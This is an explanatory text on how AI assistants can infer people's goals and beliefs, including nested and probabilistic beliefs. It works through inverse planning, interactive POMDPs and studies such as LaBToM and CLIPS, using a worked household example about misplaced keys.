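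An assistant that assumes Ana believes the same facts it does only has to consider whether she wants the charger or the keys. Her walk has a probability of 0.9 if she wants the charger and 0.1 if she wants the keys, so this assistant assigns a probability of 0.90 to her wanting the charger.

The two assistants should act differently. Suppose telling Ana again where the keys are has a downside of one unit for her and a possible benefit of five. By the first assistant's credences, the expected value of speaking is 5 × 0.44 − 1 = 1.2 units, so it should tell her. The second assistant should stay silent, because even if it supposes that Ana might have wanted the keys and gone the wrong way by accident, the expected value is only 5 × 0.10 − 1 = −0.5 units.

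The first assistant doesn't need an exact figure for Ana's belief. Let q be the probability it assigns, before she moves, to her being mistaken. After she moves, the probability it assigns to her being mistaken and wanting the keys is 0.45q / (0.5 + 0.4q). This is above 0.2, the point at which speaking becomes worthwhile, whenever q is more than about 0.27.

The assistant can use the same method to predict what Ana will do when she finds no keys in the drawer. Suppose her credences were 0.7 for the drawer, 0.2 for her coat pocket and 0.1 for the bowl. Finding no keys in the drawer reduces the first to 0, and by Bayes' rule her credence rises to about 0.67 for the coat and 0.33 for the bowl. The assistant can therefore expect her to try the coat next. If she had been certain of the drawer, she would have no credence left to redistribute, and the assistant could not use Bayes' rule to predict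 what she believes next.

The assistant can also learn about the world from what Ana does. Suppose she put her keys in either the drawer or the bowl while the assistant was in another room. She knows where they are, but the assistant considers the two places equally likely. If she says she wants her keys and then walks to the bowl, the assistant's credence that they are there rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

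### How closely the model matches people's judgements

Baker and colleagues ran two experiments with scenes like the one of the student who walks past the Korean truck. In the first, 16 participants watched 73 scenes and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed about the far parking spot before setting off. In the second, 176 participants saw the paths of someone looking for one of three food carts in 19 scenes. They knew which carts the person preferred but could not see the carts, so they had to infer the carts' locations from the path.

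The researchers compared their model with three simpler ones. The first assumes that the agent knows the true state of the world, like the assistant that assumes Ana knows the same facts it does. The second assumes that walking takes no effort, and the third uses only cues such as movement towards a truck. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

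| Model | What the agent wants | What the agent believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows the true state | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model without false beliefs fails to predict ratings of belief, and it also predicts ratings of desire less accurately. Leaving out one kind of mental state distorts the inference about the other, as it did with Ana's charger.

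Motion cues predicted the belief ratings as well as the full model did, but they needed ten weights fitted to people's answers, and 48 different ones for the second experiment. Baker and colleagues also excluded five scenes from the first experiment because no rational agent would have acted that way, so the results do not cover irrational behaviour.

The students in the animations had no real beliefs, so a high correlation means the model's inferences match people's inferences, which may themselves be wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that people plan well when they walk towards food, but that observers may expect them to be just as rational in situations where they plan badly.

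### Judging sentences about belief

People also describe beliefs in words, such as "she thinks the keys might be in the bowl". *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) presents LaBToM, a model that estimates how likely such a sentence is to be true. In the paper's experiment, a player moves through a maze to reach one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and the keys may be hidden in boxes.

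LaBToM uses a small language model to translate the sentence into a formula about the player's credences. Each belief word has a threshold: 0.75 for "believes", 0.70 for "likely", 0.20 for "might" and 0.95 for "must". If Ana's credence that the keys are in the bowl is 0.3, she thinks they might be there but doesn't believe they are. LaBToM then infers the player's goal and credences from their movements, and adds up the probabilities of the hypotheses in which the formula is true.

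Each hypothesis about the player's belief is a set of credences, so the model can represent uncertainty about what the player thinks separately from the player's own uncertainty.

One group of participants watched the player and wrote sentences about what the player believed, at that moment or at the start. The researchers kept 469 suitable sentences. Two other groups, of 94 and 104 people, rated a selection of them at several points in 20 scenes. When the player walked away from box 3, people and the model both rated it fairly likely that the player believed this box was empty. Both ratings fell when the player found box 2 empty and turned back towards box 3.

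Across all the rated sentences, LaBToM's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.76. The correlation was 0.10 for a version that assumed the player knew where everything was, and 0.40 for a version in which the player could not plan to fetch a key first. GPT-4o, a multimodal language model from 2024, reached 0.52 at best, when the researchers gave it a written description of the scene and people's ratings of other sentences. It often gave high ratings to sentences that people found unlikely. Because GPT-4o is now old, its result is weak evidence about current models.

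Ying and colleagues chose LaBToM's thresholds to fit the same ratings, which favours it. They report that it still beat the alternatives with the least favourable settings. LaBToM also rated about 70% of the sentences higher in the scene they were written for than in a scene where the player moved differently. Many of the other sentences were plausible in both scenes.

Listing every hypothesis takes a lot of computation. To keep the number finite, LaBToM divides each set of credences into three equal parts and considers every way of distributing them among the possible worlds. For n worlds, this gives n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 possible beliefs. Ana's keys and charger, each in the drawer or the bowl, make four worlds and 20 possible beliefs. Ten objects, each in one of two places, make 1,024 worlds and about 179 million possible beliefs. The maze scenes had 120 to 5,940 combinations of goal, state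 and belief, and processing one action took 0.1 to 20 seconds. Larger homes would need a method that samples the hypotheses instead of listing them.

### Choosing how to help

To help, the assistant has to choose an action based on its credences. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant called CLIPS that uses both what a person does and what they say. In one household example, a person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to infer from the plates that it should bring three of each.

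CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both of them, carries out their own part and mentions a few important steps of the assistant's part. A language model estimates how likely the person's words would be under each plan. The assistant multiplies this by the probability of the person's actions and by its starting credence, which gives a credence in each goal. It then chooses the action a with the lowest expected cost,

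Σ P(g | actions and words) × C(a; g),

where C(a; g) is the estimated cost of reaching goal g if the assistant starts with a.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this calculation can mislead an assistant that has not yet moved. The assistant could treat its own inactivity as part of the shared plan and conclude that the person has a goal that needs no help. CLIPS therefore updates its credences only on what the person does and says.

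They tested it on 30 problems in a maze with gems, keys and doors. A hundred people each saw 15 of the problems and judged what the person wanted and how the assistant should help. In the table, precision is the share of the chosen forms of help that were among the best available.

| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision of help | Length of plan compared with CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
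| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| Literal reading of the request | none | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | not measured |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 | not measured |

Words and actions together were much more informative than either alone. In 25 simulated household problems, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63 when it used both, compared with 0.37 from words only and 0.25 from actions only. In all of these tests, a program played the person being helped. GPT-4V has since been superseded.

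CLIPS has no variable for what the person believes about the room. It assumes that they know the state of the world and plan accordingly, so it would make the same mistake about Ana as the assistant that gave the charger a credence of 0.90. LaBToM does represent the person's beliefs, but it only evaluates sentences and does not act.

*Where is My Favourite Toy* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2024) simulates a robot helping someone who has a false belief, much as in Ana's case. A player puts a skateboard in one storage room and goes outside. A second player takes the skateboard and leaves a ball in its place. If the first player returns to that room, the robot infers that they want the skateboard and wrongly expect to find it there. If they go to the other room, where they think the ball is, it infers that they want the ball. When the player wants the skateboard, the robot can explain that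 it is in use, or ask the second player to give it up and deliver it.

The inferences mostly matched the answers Hellou and colleagues had written down as correct, but the study had no human participants. When the first player put the skateboard away, the model wrongly inferred a preference for the ball, although the designers had assumed that the player preferred neither toy. The model gave a large reward for playing with a toy and included no other reason for putting one away, such as going for a walk. The method also uses later actions to interpret earlier ones, which an assistant cannot do if it has to help before those later actions happen. In one scenario, this let the method detect a belief one step before the player had revealed it.

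### What the person has seen, and what they have forgotten

A robot can arrive at a credence like the 0.8 that Ana was mistaken partly by tracking what a person is able to see. The robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* does this in a simulated home where somebody moved most of the objects while a person was out. When the person returns, the robot follows them through the rooms and estimates their route between sightings. Whenever an object would have been in the person's view, the robot copies the object's position from its own map to its map of what the person believes.

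The estimated positions differed from the person's actual beliefs by an average of 0.36 metres per object. Perfect detection of objects and people did not reduce this error, and inaccuracies in the simulator caused errors of up to 0.25 metres even in a home where nothing had moved. When the robot's language model considered one object at a time, about 77% of the objects it mentioned were relevant to the person's activity, but it mentioned only 41% of the relevant objects. When it received the whole list at once, it mentioned 86% of the relevant objects, but only 56% of those it mentioned were relevant. The researchers prefer the first method because they expect people to mind unnecessary interruptions more than the absence of useful ones.

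The simulated person noticed everything in view and remembered it, which makes the task easier than it would be with Ana. The map also records only one believed position for each object, with no credences, and the robot does not use the person's actions to correct the map. The researchers suggest replacing "seen" and "not seen" with a confidence that depends on the viewing angle or on how long the object was visible. This confidence could be the starting credence for inverse planning.

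People also forget, and *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a user who plans well but has a poor memory. At each step, the user loses each memory of an important object with probability θ, then forms credences from the memories that remain. In the task, the user sees an object in a room at the bottom of a T-shaped maze and must then go to the arm at the top that contains the same object.

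Different values of θ produce recognisably different behaviour. With θ = 0, the user looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. With θ = 0.4, they look for longer, and with θ = 0.7, they go back to check. With θ = 1, looking is pointless, so they guess. An assistant that ignored the user's memory might take the return trip as evidence of a different goal.

The assistant must infer both θ and what the user remembers at the moment. The number of possible memories grows quickly with time, so Zhu and colleagues use nested particle filtering, which tracks a sample of guesses:

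1. Keep a set of guesses about θ and, for each, a set of guesses about the user's current memories.
2. After each step, let the memories in each guess fade at the rate that its θ implies.
3. Work out the credences that these memories would produce, and how likely the user's latest action would then be.
4. Give more weight to the guesses that made the action likely, and less to the others.

The average estimate of θ had lost 90% of its initial error after 45 steps and was within 0.01 of the true value after 100. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the early observations did not distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because both values lead to similar actions, but later observations did.

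An assistant was then trained to help by reminding the user of what they had seen or by suggesting an action, which carried a larger penalty. It rarely interrupted users with good memories and mostly gave reminders to those with moderate ones. It suggested actions to users who forgot almost everything, because they would have forgotten a reminder too.

All the users were simulated and forgot exactly as the assistant's model assumed, so the experiment shows that the method can recover θ when that model is right. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their account of memory is probably too simple for realistic users.

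### False beliefs in search-and-rescue teams

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (2021), Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard tested a similar approach on real people. Teams of three searched a collapsed office building in Minecraft for victims and could leave numbered markers to inform one another. Two players had a key in which marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "regular victim here". The third player's key swapped these two meanings, and the players didn't know that their keys might differ.

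The ToMCAT agent had to infer which player had the different key from what appeared on each player's screen and which markers they placed. A player who puts marker 2 beside a victim may be following their own key or the meaning the team agreed on. ToMCAT therefore has one variable for each player's original key and another for the team's choice, and infers them together.

In 52 missions, ToMCAT identified the right player 65% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On 12 further missions that human observers also judged, ToMCAT was right 41% of the time and the observers were right 33% of the time, a difference of only one team.

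ToMCAT made mistakes partly because some players hardly used markers, which left little evidence. One player used marker 2 for rooms with rubble to clear, a meaning that was in neither key and therefore in none of ToMCAT's hypotheses. ToMCAT also assumed that players noticed every victim on their screens. It started with the information that exactly one person was mistaken and what the mistake could be, an advantage that an assistant at home would lack.

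### Many explanations for the same behaviour

The main theoretical objection to inverse planning is that any behaviour always has more than one explanation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair (p, R), where p is a planner and R is a reward function. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality, limitations and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

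Suppose the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state, so there is nothing more to learn by watching. Every reward function is still possible. For any R, there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour, namely one that produces it whatever the reward is. For Ana's search, the possible explanations include these:

- She wants her keys and searches for them sensibly.
- She values making exactly the movements that she makes, and nothing else.
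- She wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever she wanted.
- She wants to avoid finding her keys, and always chooses the action that is worst for her purpose.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The last explanation requires a program hardly longer than the first, because it only reverses the sign of the reward and of the planner. The programs for the second and third contain little beyond a description of Ana's behaviour. A realistic account of her must also separate her wishes from her biases, which makes its program longer.

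This part of the argument is weaker than the first, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in some artificial languages the sensible explanation would be the shortest. They argue that this would not happen in any reasonable language, but researchers have not agreed on what makes a language reasonable.

The choice matters because an assistant acts on it. A forum post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares the problem to two scientific theories that always make the same predictions. No data can change their relative probability, but either theory will do for making predictions. The first and last explanations of Ana's search also predict the same movements, but under one the assistant should bring her the keys and under the other it should hide them. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, whatever an assistant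 does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make the assistant's loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

### Narrowing the explanations down

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an assistant needs assumptions about people that it can't learn by observing them. The Bayesian models already assume that goals come from a short list, that beliefs depend on what people have seen, and that β is positive, which means people tend to choose what they think is best. If Ana always picked the worst action, β would have to be negative, and the model assigns negative values zero probability.

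People seem to make similar assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that humans often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which they could not do from behaviour alone. In the food-truck experiments, people's judgements closely matched those of the Bayesian model, which fits this view. But a shared assumption can be false of a particular person. If Ana goes to the drawer every morning out of habit, an assistant whose model allows only for forgetting will infer that she has a bad memory, and will become more confident of this with each morning it observes.

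The assistant can also ask Ana, "Are you looking for your keys?" Suppose the bowl is upstairs, so fetching the keys takes 4 units of effort and saves Ana 10 if she wants them and is mistaken about where they are. After her walk to the drawer, fetching them at once is worth 10 × 0.44 − 4 = 0.4 units. Asking first causes one unit of annoyance, but the assistant then fetches the keys only if she says yes. Ignoring the small chance that she wants them and knows where they are, asking is worth 0.44 × (10 − 4) − 1 = 1.6 units. CLIPS cannot choose to ask, because it compares only the effort of reaching each goal and does not account for the value of information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose clarifying questions as a next step.

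The theoretical problem remains even when Ana answers a question, because speaking is also behaviour. The assistant has to assume that she understands the question, knows what she wants and answers honestly. These assumptions are usually safe for a question about keys, but less safe for questions about what people want from their lives or why they did something.

Once the assistant has made its assumptions, more varied evidence helps resolve the ordinary ambiguities that remain. Watching Ana walk to the drawer ten times may reveal little, because she would go there whether she wanted the charger or wrongly believed her keys were inside. If the assistant sees her choose when both objects are in plain view, a false belief about where they are can't explain her choice, so it learns more about what she usually wants. Similarly, the assistant could distinguish the user with θ = 0.4 from one with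 θ = 0.6 once it had seen enough situations in which the two would act differently. More varied evidence can't rule out that Ana wants to avoid her keys and plans badly, because she would act the same in every situation as if she wanted them and planned well.

Sometimes the assistant does not need to choose between the remaining explanations. In one of the CLIPS problems, the person asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. CLIPS unlocks the one that leads to two of the gems the person might want, instead of the one that leads to a single gem. When Ana reaches for the drawer, the assistant can say that the charger is inside and the keys are in the bowl, which helps her whichever of the two she wants.

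## How can beliefs be both nested and probabilistic?

Inverse planning gives the assistant credences about what Ana wants and believes, but it models only her beliefs about her keys and charger, not her beliefs about the assistant. The logical representations can express beliefs about beliefs, but not credences. To combine the two, the assistant needs credences about Ana's credences, including her credences about the assistant.

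### Why an average is not enough

Suppose the assistant estimates a probability of 0.8 that Ana is 95% sure her keys are in the drawer, and a probability of 0.2 that she is only 5% sure, because she may have heard them land in the bowl. To save space, a programmer might store only the average, 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77.

The average leads to a wrong prediction. Suppose asking the assistant takes Ana one unit of effort and going to the wrong place first wastes five. If c is the probability she gives the more likely place, she expects to waste 5(1 − c) units by going there without asking, so she will ask only if c is below 0.8.

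| Ana's credence in the drawer | Expected loss if she does not ask | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 (the average) | 1.15 | asks |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | goes to the drawer |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | goes to the bowl |

An assistant that stores the average will wait for a question, although Ana would not ask one in either case. It needs a distribution over credences, which gives a probability to each set of credences Ana might have. LaBToM, the model that rates sentences about a player's beliefs, already has such a distribution, but only over the player's credences about the maze.

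Ana also has credences about the assistant, and these can change what she does. Imagine that her credence in the drawer is 0.7, with the rest on the bowl. She sets off for the drawer, and the assistant says nothing. She thinks there is a 0.9 probability that it knows where the keys are and would speak up if she were going to the wrong place. Silence is certain if the keys are in the drawer and has a probability of 0.1 if they are in the bowl, so her credence in the drawer rises to

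0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.96.

She would have asked about the keys if her credence were still 0.7, but at 0.96 she won't. If the assistant was silent only because it didn't know where the keys were, its silence has misled her. To foresee this, the assistant must represent her credences about what it knows.

### Types

Nested credences, written out level by level, would make an endless list. The assistant has credences about the keys, a distribution over Ana's credences, a distribution over her distributions over the assistant's credences, and so on. Game theorists avoid the list by using types. An agent's type is all the private information that matters for its decisions. It fixes the agent's credences about the world and about the other agents' types.

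Four types are enough for a version of Ana's case. Each row gives one type's credences:

| Type | Keys in the drawer | Keys in the bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Ana-D, nearly sure of the drawer | 0.95, with Assistant-D | 0.05, with Assistant-B |
| Ana-B, nearly sure of the bowl | 0.05, with Assistant-D | 0.95, with Assistant-B |
| Assistant-D, which left the keys alone | 1, with Ana-D | 0 |
| Assistant-B, which moved the keys | 0 | 0.8 with Ana-D, 0.2 with Ana-B |

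The real assistant moved the keys, so it is Assistant-B. It assigns probability 0.8 to Ana being Ana-D, who is 95% sure the keys are in the drawer. Ana-D assigns probability 0.95 to the assistant being Assistant-D, which is certain they are in the drawer. The assistant therefore assigns probability 0.8 to Ana being 95% sure that it thinks the keys are in the drawer. Each further row lookup gives the next order of belief, so the table's four rows define an infinite hierarchy. The table works like a Kripke model with a probability on each arrow.

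In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011, first published in 2005), Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi take the idea of a type from John Harsanyi's 1967 work. For types that contain endlessly nested beliefs, they cite Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir's 1985 paper, among others. They also point out that there are far more possible types than computer programs, so programs cannot represent most types.

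### Interactive POMDPs

A table of types has no rule for how credences change when somebody acts. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP supplies one. In an ordinary POMDP, other people's actions count as random noise in the environment. An interactive POMDP instead includes a model of the other person in the hidden state. For the assistant, it has these parts:

- a set of interactive states, each of which pairs a state of the physical world, s, with a model of Ana;
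- a set of joint actions, a, each of which combines an action by the assistant with one by Ana;
- a transition function, T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that the joint action changes the world from s to s′;
- a set of observations, o, that the assistant can make;
- an observation function, O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of each observation after the action;
- a reward function, which can depend on the model of Ana but usually depends only on the physical world and the actions.

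The assistant's belief is a probability distribution over interactive states, so it can represent that Ana knows where her keys are when the assistant does not. In this case, the assistant assigns probability 0.5 to "the keys are in the drawer and Ana is sure they are in the drawer" and 0.5 to "the keys are in the bowl and Ana is sure they are in the bowl".

A model of Ana can be intentional or subintentional. An intentional model, also called a type, assumes that she chooses the best action given her beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi divide it into those beliefs and a frame, which covers what she can do and perceive, how her actions affect the world, what she wants, and how she weighs later rewards against earlier ones.

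A subintentional model predicts Ana's actions without attributing beliefs or goals to her. It might treat all her actions as equally likely, or describe a fixed routine, which would explain her habit of opening the drawer every morning.

Two assumptions protect each agent's independence:

- **Model non-manipulability:** no action directly changes another agent's model. The assistant can't put a belief into Ana's head. It can speak or hold up the keys, and she then changes her own beliefs.
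- **Model non-observability:** no agent directly observes another's model. The assistant can only infer what Ana believes and wants from what it sees and hears.

Because of these assumptions, the transition and observation functions depend only on the physical state and the actions. Anything that affects what Ana can perceive, such as a closed door, is part of the physical state, so the assistant can still open the door to let her see.

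### The belief update

After each step, the assistant updates its credence in every pair of a physical state s′ and a type θ′ that Ana might now have. Let a_A be Ana's part of the joint action and o_A what she observes. Then

b′(s′, θ′) ∝ Σ b(s, θ) × P(a_A | θ) × T(s, a, s′) × O(s′, a, o) × O_A(s′, a, o_A) × τ(θ, a_A, o_A, θ′).

The sum covers every earlier state s, every earlier type θ with the same frame as θ′, every action Ana could have taken and every observation she could have made. The factors are:

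- b(s, θ), the assistant's earlier credence in that state and type;
- P(a_A | θ), the probability that Ana would take this action if she were of type θ;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that the world changed from s to s′;
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of what the assistant itself observed;
- O_A(s′, a, o_A), the probability that Ana observed o_A;
- τ(θ, a_A, o_A, θ′), which is 1 if that action and observation would turn the beliefs in θ into those in θ′, and 0 otherwise.

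To calculate P(a_A | θ), the assistant must solve Ana's own planning problem. If several actions tie for best, they share the probability equally, and every other action gets 0. This rule is too strict for real people, because if Ana absent-mindedly opened the wrong cupboard, the probability of every intentional model could drop to zero. The softmax rule from inverse planning would allow for such slips, and so would a subintentional model that gives every action some probability.

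The factor τ makes the update recursive. If Ana's type includes beliefs about the assistant, the assistant can work out her new beliefs only by running the same formula from her side, with itself as the other agent.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi proved that the assistant's current credences summarise everything relevant in its past observations, so it doesn't have to store a history, whereas an assistant using perspective functions does.

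### Two players and a tiger

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the update with a game. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, opening the tiger door loses 100, and listening loses 1. A player who listens has an 85% chance of hearing a growl from the correct side. With one round left, opening a door is better than listening only if the player is more than 90% sure where the tiger is.

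In the two-player version, each player either opens a door or listens. If either player opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door for the next round. A player who listens also hears a creak from the left, a creak from the right or silence, and this has a 0.9 probability of correctly indicating what the other player did.

Neither player knows where the tiger is, and player 1 knows that player 2 has a credence of 0.5 in each door. Player 1 listens and hears a growl from the left and no creak. The update then runs as follows:

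1. Player 1 solves player 2's planning problem. At 0.5, the best action is to listen, so this action has a probability of 1.
2. Nobody has opened a door, so the tiger stays where it was.
3. Player 2 also heard a growl. If it came from the left, player 2's credence in the left door is now 0.85, and if it came from the right, it is 0.15.
4. Player 1's own observation has a probability of 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 if the tiger is on the left, and 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 if it is on the right.

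| Tiger | Player 2's credence in "left" | Player 1's credence before step 4 | Probability of player 1's observation | Player 1's credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.765 | 0.72 |
| left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.765 | 0.13 |
| right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.135 | 0.02 |
| right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.135 | 0.13 |

Player 1 is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, and about 75% sure that player 2 also thinks left is more likely. Player 1 could infer this without any sign of how player 2 reacted, because both were listening to the same tiger. In the same way, when Ana looks into a drawer that the assistant can't see into, the assistant can use its own beliefs about what is in the drawer to infer what she has probably just learned.

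Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared this kind of player with one who treats the other as noise, assuming it opens each door with probability 0.1 and listens with probability 0.8. The player who models the other can expect a higher score when there are two or three rounds to play, but the same score when there is only one. In one case, after hearing a growl from the left and no other sound, this player predicts a 0.97 probability that the other will listen next, instead of 0.8. These results come from calculations within the game, not tests with people.

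### Building the levels from the bottom

If each agent's model contains a model of the other, the recursion never ends, and a computer can only approach the exact answer. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore define finite levels:

- At level 0, an agent has credences only about the physical world and treats the other's actions as noise.
- At level 1, it has credences about the physical world and about level-0 models of the other agent.
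- At level 2, its models of the other agent can be of level 0 or level 1, and so on upwards.

At level 1, the assistant can hold first-order beliefs, such as its belief that Ana thinks the keys are in the drawer. At level 2, it can also hold second-order beliefs, such as its belief that Ana thinks the assistant thinks they are there. To work out what an agent of level l should do, a program first solves the level-0 problems, then uses the results to predict actions at level 1, and continues up to level l.

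The assistant's level determines whether it can foresee the effect of its silence. A level-1 assistant models Ana as a level-0 agent, who learns nothing from the silence, so it predicts that she will still ask about her keys. A level-2 assistant can model Ana as having beliefs about what the assistant knows. It can therefore predict that she will go straight to the drawer, and it can tell her that it doesn't know where the keys are.

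An agent that reasons to any finite level may fail to predict somebody who reasons more deeply, and adding levels can't remove this limit entirely. A perfectly rational agent would have to model how the other agent models it, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this self-reference to the one behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

### The cost of nesting

If the assistant considers at most M models at each level, solving a level-l problem means solving on the order of Mˡ POMDPs. With 20 models, that is about 20 POMDPs at level 1, 400 at level 2 and 8,000 at level 3. Solving even one POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard, as is tracking beliefs in dynamic epistemic logic. With no limit on the steps, solving a POMDP is undecidable.

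Beliefs above level 1 are also hard to write down. The assistant can represent its uncertainty about Ana's credence in the drawer as a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. A level-2 belief is a distribution over such curves. These curves can have any shape, so no fixed set of numbers describes them all. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) proves that a belief of this general kind always leaves some lower-level beliefs without a probability. A programmer has to restrict the possibilities, and a simple way is to use a short list of types like the one for Ana.

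### Sampling other minds

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz approximate the belief update with an interactive particle filter. A particle is one guess about the interactive state, so it contains a physical state and a model of the other agent. If that model includes beliefs about a third layer, those beliefs are themselves a set of particles. At each step, the filter does the following:

1. For each particle, solve the other agent's planning problem and sample an action.
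2. Sample how the physical world changes.
3. Make a copy of the particle for each observation the other agent might have made, and update that agent's beliefs in each copy. If those beliefs are nested, run the whole filter again one level down.
4. Weight each copy by the probability of the other agent's observation and by the probability of one's own.
5. Draw a new set of particles of the original size, favouring those with more weight.

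In the tiger game, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz start with two particles, one for each position of the tiger. Each splits in two because player 2 may have heard either growl, which gives the four combinations in the table above. The filter then draws two particles from these four, so at least two combinations disappear. With more particles, the filter's result gets closer to the exact result. In their tests, level-2 beliefs needed considerably more particles than level-1 beliefs to reach similar accuracy.

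Sampling reduces the computation needed, but that computation still grows exponentially with the level. If every level uses 100 particles, each of the 100 particles at level 2 contains 100 of its own, which makes 10,000. Planning requires still more computation because the number of possible sequences of future observations grows exponentially with the number of steps. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz sample only the likely observations, and they report that this saves a great deal of computation but does not completely solve the problem.

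### Learning which guesses to try

*Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (Jha, Le and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of particles by choosing them better. For each level, a neural network trained on simulated behaviour proposes likely hypotheses. The program then checks how well each one explains the observed actions.

In one test, Alice wants to put two of ten blocks next to each other, and Bob wants either to help or to hinder her. Neither knows the other's goal. An observer must work out what Bob is trying to do, which depends on what Bob thinks Alice wants. The 45 possible pairs of blocks and Bob's two possible aims give 90 hypotheses. With six particles, the method was about as accurate as checking all 90.

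The network's own guess about Alice's goal was right about 17% of the time, which was enough because it only had to do better than random guessing, which would be right about 2% of the time. A network trained to name Bob's goal directly, without checking any hypotheses, did poorly.

The second test is closer to assistance, because drivers at a junction warn one another of danger. Each driver sees only part of the road and may honk if another seems unaware of a car. To predict a honk, an observer must infer what one driver thinks another has failed to see. With nine particles, Jha and colleagues' method came close to the accuracy of exact inference with 72. The network that predicted actions directly never correctly predicted a honk. The method also kept its advantage when the researchers added a fourth car or an inattentive driver.

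All the people in these tests were simulated, and they reasoned the way the method assumes. The results are good evidence that learned proposals can reduce computation, but they don't show that the method can infer what real drivers believe. Jha and colleagues tested it only up to level 2.

### Uncertainty about how deeply someone reasons

An assistant may also be unsure how many levels Ana uses. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, give each level k a probability from a Poisson distribution,

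f(k; λ) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!,

where λ is the average level. A level-0 agent acts at random or follows a simple rule, and each higher level chooses the best response to the levels below. The agent doesn't know λ, so it starts with a Gamma distribution over it, with parameters a and b and an average of a/b. After m rounds in which the other agent plays at levels k₁ to kₘ, the new average is

(a + k₁ + … + kₘ) / (b + m).

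With a = 3 and b = 2, the assistant starts with an average level of 1.5. If Ana then acts at levels 1, 0 and 1, the average falls to (3 + 2) / (2 + 3) = 1. The assistant now assigns a probability of 0.37 to her reasoning at level 0 and the same probability to level 1.

Zhu and colleagues offer two ways to calculate the best responses. In the simpler one, each agent assumes that everybody else is exactly one level below it, and a program solves one fully observed planning problem per level, only once. In the other, the agent assumes a mixture of lower levels, which would normally require solving a POMDP. The framework instead uses a shortcut called QMDP, which averages each action's long-term value over the possible levels. The program then solves about one problem per level every time its beliefs change.

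This takes much less computation than an interactive POMDP, but it leaves out much of what matters in Ana's case. Everyone in the framework sees the true state of the world, so Ana can't be wrong about her keys. The update also requires the assistant to know the level at which she acted, but walking to the drawer may be the best action at several levels. QMDP treats the uncertainty as if it would disappear after the next step, so the assistant would assign no value to a question that only reveals how she reasons. Zhu and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

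### Programs that contain other people's reasoning

A probabilistic program makes random choices, so each run produces one possible course of events. Conditioning the program on evidence keeps the courses that fit the evidence and adjusts their probabilities according to Bayes' rule. *Social cognition*, a chapter of the online textbook probmods, explains that a programmer can put one such inference inside another in the language WebPPL. The outer inference is about a person, and the inner one represents that person's reasoning. *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning* (Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2014) used this technique to model theory of mind.

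*Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (Jacobs, Széles and Stein, 2025) gives an example in which Alice and Bob want to meet at one of two places but can't communicate. Alice's program picks a place according to its popularity, runs Bob's program to predict where he will go, and keeps only the runs in which the two places match. Bob's program does the same with Alice's, and the nesting ends with a version of Bob's program that chooses by popularity alone.

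If 60% of people prefer the first place, the probabilities develop like this:

| Who is reasoning | Popularity raised to the power | Probability of the first place |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, without thinking about Alice | 1 | 0.60 |
| Alice, thinking about that Bob | 2 | 0.69 |
| Bob, thinking about that Alice | 3 | 0.77 |
| Alice, thinking about that Bob | 4 | 0.84 |

Each extra level multiplies by the popularity once more, so with enough levels both are almost certain to choose the more popular place. In this game the nested inferences reduce to one formula, so a computer doesn't have to simulate them.

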